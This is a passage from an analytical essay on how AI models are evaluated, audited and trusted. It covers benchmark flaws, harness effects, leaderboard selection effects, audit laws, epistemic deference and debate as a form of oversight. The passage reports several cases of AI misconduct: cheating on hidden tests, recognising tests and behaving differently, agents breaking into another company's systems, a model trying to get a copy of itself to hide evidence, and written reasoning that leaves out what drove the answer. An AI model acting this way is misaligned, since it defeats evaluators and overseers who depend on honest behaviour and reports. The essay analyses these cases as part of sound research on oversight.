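The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required details that could not be inferred from the task description. One test rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description did not ask for. One description mentioned a single error in a mathematics library, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, so a model that fixed only the error described failed the tests.

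The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the full set. If no model could pass those 82 without inside information, a model without it could score at most about 84 per cent. The best score had already risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so a difference of a point or two between leading models was weak evidence of which was better.

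Some models did have information that the task descriptions left out, because developers train them on public code that includes these projects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the description didn't mention, and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, sometimes word for word. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

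OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken.

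Some models scored above 70 per cent, which would have been impossible if 30 per cent of the tasks could not be passed. They must therefore have passed some broken tasks, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or because the tests were too lenient. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, lenient tests were the fault the engineers named most often. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

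These audits were better at finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that a model often failed, which would seldom include tasks whose tests let poor work through. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests, which suggests that overlooking lenient tests matters. OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it discredited a benchmark it had made and then one it had recommended, which makes its findings easier to believe.

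### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goals of short games by trying things, without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. It used a different harness for each score. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it affects how much the model can remember from one move to the next.

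With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, it also kept its earlier reasoning and used a feature designed by OpenAI to condense long sessions. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
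|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher through the adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness, and the run cost less.

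Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The adapter score may be more useful to a business that plans to use those tools, and the standard score to one that plans to switch between providers.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and says that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra still had a very large lead, 62.7 per cent to 7.8 per cent. But Sol would also have done better with its maker's tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings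 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described that effect in July, before Astra came out.

A score also depends on what the tester counts as success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated these cases:

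| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A customer who wants work done within the rules should prefer the first method, which counts cheating as failure. But this method may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

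METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR, an independent evaluator, therefore had to rely partly on results from the company selling the model.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then estimates a score for each model from all the votes, using a formula similar to the one for ranking chess players. If two models have scores a and b, the chance that voters prefer the first is

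1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of votes, while a lead of 11 means winning just under 52 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some large developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they chose to release. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

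Private testing can raise a model's score by luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a typical error was about 11 points. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of ten identical copies would on average score about 17 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points.

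The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena rightly objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted. It also said any developer could test as many versions as it liked if the site had capacity. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

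New votes remove the effect of luck, but a developer still benefits from choosing the version that voters like best. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may have been luck, but a developer with 27 versions can also look for real differences. Arena sees this testing as a service that helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if a buyer wants what Arena's voters want. But voters often cannot check the answers, and people who judge answers in a hurry approve many wrong ones.

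The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's first response because it did not address model developers' freedom to hide their weaker scores. He thought this freedom encouraged them to game the system and hid useful evidence of their skill at building models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions.

Developers with many models on the site also see more of what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. In an experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, but helped little with other tasks. Arena answered that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result does not show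 that a model would gain as much with human voters. Even so, a model that improves mainly on one kind of test is a poor choice for a buyer with other kinds of work.

A developer can also fund a benchmark used to test its own systems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them and that Epoch was holding some problems back as a check. But in January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that it should have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems more about OpenAI's role. Good tests are expensive and developers have the money, so a buyer should not dismiss every benchmark that a developer has funded, but she should look for a score on problems the developer has never seen.

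### When the product recognises the test

Some products can detect when they are being tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

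An AI system may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. It trains on text that includes descriptions of tests, and many tests have unrealistic details that give them away. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about its test environment.

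A model that recognises a test may behave the same as it would in a real task. But suppose a model breaks the rules in 5 per cent of real tasks, recognises nine in ten tests, and never breaks the rules in the tests it recognises. Testers will see it break the rules in only 0.5 per cent of tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this even once, they would need about 600 tests, instead of the 60 they would need if it recognised none. If it recognised every test, they would never see it break the rules, however many tests they ran.

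A better score on a safety test can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. Astra may be better behaved, but it could also have got this score by being better at recognising such tests. Outsiders need their own tests and evidence from real use to tell which explanation is right.

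METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

METR is right that a clean result is reassuring only if the test would have caught the problem. Its first inference is weaker, because a method that catches careless misbehaviour may still miss what a model takes care to hide. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR credited OpenAI with making hidden misbehaviour easier to find by monitoring how its staff's AI systems behave in real use and by avoiding penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, since penalties could teach them to hide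 their intentions. METR added that outsiders cannot tell from pre-release tests whether a model has learned to evade this monitoring, because checking that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What each tester can see

Most published information about a new model comes from its developer, usually in a document called a system card. The developer can see everything, including early versions and failed tests, but it also decides what to publish and whether a bad result should delay the release.

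Outside evaluators see less than the developer does. For METR's report on Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without safety restrictions, along with the model's full written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. METR understood that these teams would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone at their request. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, included the same note about OpenAI's approval.

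Even if OpenAI never uses its right to block METR's reports, that right makes them less informative. A reader who sees five reassuring reports cannot tell whether OpenAI blocked a sixth. The same problem arises when a developer tests 27 models and publishes the score of only one.

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models before release. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not need developers' fees, and its staff can work with classified information about weapons. But it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. It also relies on developers for early access, which may discourage it from embarrassing them.

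An evaluator who works inside a laboratory could watch how staff use unreleased models and how the company responds to warnings. This would help with the problem METR described, because a model is less likely to mistake ordinary work for a test. But the company could still limit what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's October 2026 assessment. An evaluator who spends every day with the company's staff may also come to share their views or hope for a job there.

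| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (system card) | Developer | Developer | What the developer decides or the law requires | Developer decides what to do |
| Outside evaluator such as METR | Mostly donors; the developer supplies access | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | What the developer approves, plus anything based on public information | Developer decides what to do |
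| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Institute, if the developer cooperates | Usually what the institute and developer agree | Institute can warn, but not block a release |
| Evaluator inside a laboratory | Depends on the agreement | Needs the developer's consent | Depends on the agreement | Developer decides, unless it has agreed otherwise |
| Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report | State can seek a penalty if the developer broke the law |

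### Audit laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. From 2028 they must also hire an auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law's requirements for the plan, including the requirement to follow it.

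The law makes the auditor more independent than the auditors of Gujarat's plants were under the old system. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer can insist that it read documents on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe its methods, any conflicts of interest and any serious failure to comply.

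But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the developer's decision to rehire the auditor the next year might. The Illinois law does not require the random assignment, central funding or repeat measurements used in the Gujarat experiment.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but generally has to explain why. The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), notes that the state has no explicit right to see the full report. But the law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have one sometimes.

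Fines go up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. If skipping a safety test saved a developer 5 million dollars, the first fine would not deter it even if the auditor were certain to notice. But a company with revenue of 500 million dollars would lose 5 million in sales if a bad report drove away 1 per cent of its business. Publishing the reports may therefore deter developers more than the fines do, so it matters how much developers can redact.

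An audit of this kind also depends on what the developer promised. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with vague or modest standards will pass more easily than one with precise and demanding ones. The law limits this by listing topics the plan must cover, but it lets the developer set the thresholds for dangerous abilities.

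Other states require less. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was removed in later negotiations. New York and California already had laws requiring large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that neither law makes them hire one.

In 2026 California added a voluntary system under SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027. Independent verification organisations will assess AI systems and models. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the system as a flexible framework directed by the state's Government Operations Agency. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis, compared these organisations to "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations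 opposed it. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

A voluntary assessment helps buyers only if enough of them look for it. Developers who expect to do well will probably volunteer, and those who expect to do badly can decline. If most buyers treated a missing assessment as a bad sign, the weaker developers would have to take part too. A register of auditors may help buyers find a qualified one, but they would still have to ask who was paying for the audit.

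US federal law does not yet require such audits. DLA Piper describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that developers hire. If Congress passed an equivalent audit requirement, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal requirement instead of the state's.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If a developer's documents do not show whether it has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever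 is higher. However, the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so these powers protect users only if it has enough staff and chooses to use them.

### Whether auditors restore the buyer's protection

The first argument for outside auditing is that customers can't punish a defect they don't notice. Almost no customer can find out whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or ignored a warning from its own staff. An auditor with access to internal records can, and one audit serves millions of users. A developer who expects an audit also has a reason to behave better beforehand. In Gujarat, for example, industrial plants polluted less once their auditors reported honestly.

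The case against relying on audits is that a customer who cannot judge a developer's safety work cannot judge an audit of it either. She has to trust the auditor's skill and honesty, and perhaps also the regulator who approved the auditor. Few people know enough about leading models to audit them, and many of those people have worked, or may want to work, for the companies they would judge. A confident audit could even make things worse if customers stopped looking for problems because they thought the auditor had already looked.

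Auditing moves the dependence to the auditor, but that can still help because it is easier to find out who pays an auditor than whether a model is safe. A regulator can also have a second team repeat part of an audit without telling the first team which part, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Customers would then have evidence of how often auditors are wrong, even if they could not follow an audit themselves. Illinois has made a start by requiring auditors to describe their methods and conflicts of interest, but without repeat checks like these, its residents will have no direct way to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

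Most customers will also learn little from the Illinois audits about the quality of the service they are buying. A developer could have an excellent plan for preventing its model from helping to build a biological weapon and still sell an assistant that misreads the renewal dates in leases. A property manager concerned about the dates should look at a benchmark made from similar contracts, or check the assistant's work on a random sample of her own leases.

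## Deciding how far to rely on an AI whose work one cannot judge

A doctor runs a program that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The program has a good record, but no one can follow how it reached this prediction. The doctor still has to decide how much weight to give the prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether she may defer to the program the way the patient defers to her.

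### Whether an AI can be an authority

Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, meaning sources so much better placed than the user to find the truth in some field that she has reason to defer to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) develops this idea. Whether a source is an authority depends on the user, so a mechanic is an authority on gearboxes for most drivers but not for another mechanic. It also depends more on how well the source performs than on its inner workings, so a program that reads X-rays better than radiologists do could qualify.

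Other philosophers say that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Lange replies that these definitions must be too narrow, because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. That reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that AI systems serve as authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) objects that genuine expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, but accepts that a person and an AI system together could have it. The objection matters more for advice than for predictions. A patient can use an accurate forecast from a program that understands nothing, but she may also want to know what would change the forecast.

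A user can treat an authoritative AI system's answer, like a human expert's, as one reason among her own, or let it replace them so that she never wrongly overrules it. Lange thinks the objections to replacement are stronger for AI than for human experts. Users may assume that if a system has excellent statistics, its answer already reflects whatever they know. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns their listeners, and he thinks AI systems give fewer such signs. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output may also be left with no reasons for her conclusion.

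Lange therefore wants users to weigh an AI's answer alongside what else they know. A user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the field in which people have tested it, the system has shown bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or she knows something the system probably did not consider. He thinks that few current systems meet his standard for an authority, and that narrow medical-imaging programs with rigorous clinical tests come closest.

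This rule is closer to replacement than it looks, because the user defers whenever no exception applies. Much then depends on how well she recognises the exceptions. Suppose a program gives 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 50 wrong. If a doctor overrules it 40 times and is right in 25 of those cases, she corrects 25 mistakes and adds 15, so the total falls to 40. If she is right in only 15, the total rises to 60. She can find out whether she is reducing the number of mistakes by recording each case in which she overrules the program and checking later who was right.

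### Instruments and opacity

A driver relies on her fuel gauge because it has been right before, but she doesn't trust it the way she trusts her mechanic. *Of Opaque Oracles* takes a similar view of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. It argues that relying on such a system requires evidence that it is reliable, but not trust in the system itself, and that the trust belongs to the researchers who tested it.

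*Of Opaque Oracles* replies to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen. Scientists usually cope with methods they do not understand by trusting colleagues who do. Koskinen argues that this fails for neural networks because nobody understands everything a network has learned in training. Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority would then never reach anyone who has the evidence. The paper responds with the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists could compare its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The chain therefore ends with people who have evidence that the program works, although they cannot explain each prediction.

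Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes the popular argument that people may trust AI blindly because they already trust human experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. The cases differ because even when a patient cannot follow a doctor's reasoning, another doctor often can, and can find a mistake in it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that an AI system might be both an instrument and something like an expert.

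Unlike a fuel gauge, which measures one quantity and fails in a few familiar ways, a chatbot answers questions about leases, rashes and gearboxes in much the same tone. Testing its answers about leases reveals little about its answers about rashes, so its user is in effect relying on thousands of instruments, most of which nobody has tested.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that opacity can prevent a doctor from gaining knowledge even from a reliable program. In their example, a program makes a prediction about breast cancer. The program might have malfunctioned, the doctor could not tell if it had, and a mistake would be serious. Even if the prediction is true, from her point of view it could easily have been false. On their view, she is then right by luck and so does not know that the prediction is true.

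*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) suggests that demanding full transparency may be too strict, since purely human science also draws uncertain conclusions from limited evidence. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) argues that a good enough track record can justify trust in an AI that nobody can explain.

Schmidt and colleagues may be right about knowledge, but a doctor often has to act without it. If the program is right about 90 patients in 100 and she is right about 80, ignoring it would harm patients. Their argument is a better reason to guard against malfunctions than to ignore the program. She could, for example, regularly run it on past patients whose outcomes she knows.

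### Handing over one's thinking

Some people would worry about depending on an AI whose work they cannot judge, even if it were never wrong. Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, asks whether they should. He imagines a man, Ted, who believes whatever his online sources tell him, knows nothing about their quality and never checks. Ahlstrom-Vij assumes that what matters in forming beliefs is getting truths and avoiding falsehoods.

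He then asks whether any problem with Ted's habit is a problem with outsourcing as such, meaning one that Ted could solve only by giving up the habit. A cook who burns her food does not have a problem with heat as such, because she could keep using heat and stir more often. If Ted's sources mislead him, he could learn to judge them, or someone could give him better ones, as schools do for pupils when they choose qualified teachers and accurate textbooks. Teaching Ted to judge sources might be harder, since experiments show that people detect lies only slightly better than chance.

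Ahlstrom-Vij argues that Ted need not be irrational for not investigating his sources, because he has nothing to gain from it if they are reliable. If he investigates well, he will carry on as before, and if he investigates badly, he may switch to worse sources.

Ted's sources could also be reliable only by luck, so Ahlstrom-Vij requires that they would have stayed reliable if things had gone slightly differently. A good school meets this condition if it has a competent substitute for a teacher who falls ill. Like Hardwig, he rejects the ideal of never taking anyone's word for anything.

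The argument shows that dependence need not be a fault. But it doesn't show that a user of AI can skip the investigation, because she doesn't know whether she is in Ted's fortunate position. The argument's condition is also hard to meet with AI, since a provider can replace a reliable model overnight with one that nobody outside the company has tested. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that not everyone can be like Ted, because somebody has to do the inquiry. If all users stopped checking, a provider would hear about fewer of its mistakes, and Ted's sources would probably get worse.

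### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A user deciding whether to rely on an AI can look for the same five kinds of evidence that Goldman recommends for human experts. Arguments are the easiest to get, and she can check some of them herself, for example by reading a clause in her lease that the AI cites.

Judging an AI's expertise by how well it argues is much less reliable. Goldman treats a quick, smooth reply as a weak sign of expertise, but a language model replies that way whether or not it is right. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for demeanour. Developers who train models on users' approval have created something like that market.

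Reading the model's written reasoning may not help either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see a model as humanlike and superior, and to defer to it. The reasoning can also leave out what produced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, but a user cannot tell whether a newer model's reasoning is more complete.

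People can appraise AI systems with benchmarks and audits, but these have the same weaknesses as any critic's verdict. Professional exams are a poor substitute. When a person passes a medical exam, examiners can assume that she also has abilities it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question, because the two usually go together in people. It isn't safe to assume the same about a model that passes.

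Lange notes that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures that can bias human experts. But a model's developer may earn a commission, and a seller who uses the model can give it instructions that the seller's clients never see. Goldman's warning about biases shared by a whole field also applies. If every developer trains models to please users, a user will not discover the bias by comparing models from different companies.

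AI compares best with human experts in how easily a user can test its track record. Few surgeons would answer 500 test questions for a prospective patient, but a model can do so in minutes. A user can choose questions whose answers she will learn later, as Goldman's novice does with eclipses. This also ensures that the model did not see the answers in training. But the record covers only that model and that kind of question, and it leaves out mistakes she never discovers.

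### When several models agree

Agreement is the remaining source of evidence, and a user can put one question to three AI systems for less than the price of a single human opinion. Suppose that each system is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9 per cent of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3 per cent of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time, the same as one system alone.

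Real systems probably fall somewhere between. The middle row of the table assumes that all three fail together on 5 per cent of questions and that their other errors are independent.

| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97.2% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Half shared | 94.2% | 86% | 94.2% |
| Identical | 90% | 100% | 90% |

As AI assistants' errors become more alike, the assistants give unanimous answers more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If three assistants nearly always agree, that may be a reason for a user to trust their agreement less rather than feel reassured by it.

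*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying from several good suppliers therefore only partly protects against shared mistakes.

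The 60 per cent figure does not measure how often two models are wrong together, and multiple-choice questions may not resemble a user's own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found a similar trend, with mistakes becoming more alike as models improved. They also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

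If two assistants both searched the web and found the same mistaken page, their agreement adds no evidence, just as the agreement of a guru's followers adds none in Goldman's example. A user therefore learns more by checking an AI's answer against a different kind of evidence, such as a measurement or the original document, than by asking another AI. Disagreement between systems still shows that at least one is wrong and where a human check would be most useful.

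### Making an answer easier to check

Developers can also try to get answers from AI in a form that a less capable person or program can verify. The most secure form is a formal proof. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The user needs to trust the checker and read the theorem, but doesn't need to trust whoever found the proof. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems this way, after people had translated them into Lean.

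A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified software systems. The bugs arose where the proofs relied on false assumptions, for example about other software. Formal proof is also of little use for judging whether a lease is fair, because nobody has a definition of fairness that a program could check.

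An AI critic can point to possible flaws in ordinary text and code. The user may be able to confirm a flaw even if she would never have found it herself. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time, and the model found more bugs than the paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

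Suppose a user catches 30 per cent of the mistakes in an AI's work, and a critic points out half of those she misses. Together they catch 65 per cent. If the critic shares most of the first model's blind spots and finds only a tenth of what she misses, they catch 37 per cent. She can measure how much the critic adds by planting errors in the work, as in a spot-check.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A full argument may have far too many branches for a judge to examine, but each debater attacks the other's weakest claim, so the judge only has to follow one branch to its end.

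Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about long stories that the judges could not read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

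Those gains came from judges who could not see the text, but a user may have all the information and still lack the ability to judge the work. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate helped AI judges that could not see the source text. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate still did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

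In two other experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that reading short written debates did not help people answer questions about difficult passages more accurately. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a deeper problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the faulty step, so the judge cannot tell the argument from a sound one.

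Debate is therefore most promising for questions where a short quotation or calculation can settle each disputed point. The experiments with AI debaters used models that developers have since replaced. Stronger models may find better evidence for the truth, but they may also write more persuasive arguments for a wrong answer, and the old results do not show which effect would be larger.

### Faults that trial and error misses

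Wentworth wrote about single-hose air conditioners to challenge the common expectation that developers will release AI systems gradually and fix any faults these methods miss as they appear. He argued that other industries fix only the problems that people notice and trace to the right cause, and that people miss many major problems or blame them on something else. Donors to an ineffective charity, for example, seldom see its results and so keep giving.

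He thought neither regulation nor time would solve this. Regulators also fix only what is obvious to them, and owners who have not noticed hot air entering the house will not start to notice just because a few years have passed.

Wentworth then added a step that applies only to AI. Developers train models on people's judgments, so training also rewards whatever people mistake for good. Trial and error therefore removes the faults that people can see and leaves those that look like successes. He concluded that slower progress in AI would not make the hard part of the problem much easier, because most of the extra time would go into fixing visible faults that developers would have fixed anyway.

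Wentworth accepted that in existing industries a hidden fault can do only so much damage before someone notices. He did not think this was true of AI, because he expected future systems to be much more capable than any industry, and therefore much better at producing results that look good but have no substance.

In his reply to Wentworth, Christiano agreed that people could easily paper over problems with AI instead of fixing them, even with plenty of time, but he disputed the evidence. He thought that when a clever argument conflicts with what many customers report, the conflict deserves investigation. The later debate about air conditioners partly supported both men, since the fault was real but smaller than Wentworth first suggested.

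The objection about large faults confuses how much harm a fault does with how easily people can trace it. Cigarettes had been killing large numbers of people for decades before Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their 1950 study linking smoking to lung cancer. Everyone could see the deaths, but they came long after the first cigarette, and people who had never smoked also got the disease. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company noticed within days. If an assistant gave millions of people slightly worse medical advice, the harm would be harder to trace, like the harm from cigarettes.

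But the history of smoking also counts against Wentworth's pessimism. No smoker could have discovered the risk from his own case, and the researchers found it by comparing lung cancer patients with other patients. A comparison can reveal faults that no user notices. For example, researchers could randomly give some clinics an AI assistant and follow the patients in all of them. Wentworth's argument is strongest where such comparisons fail. A model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, or the people judging the results might share the mistake that training rewarded. Comparisons also come too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

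### Losing the skill to check

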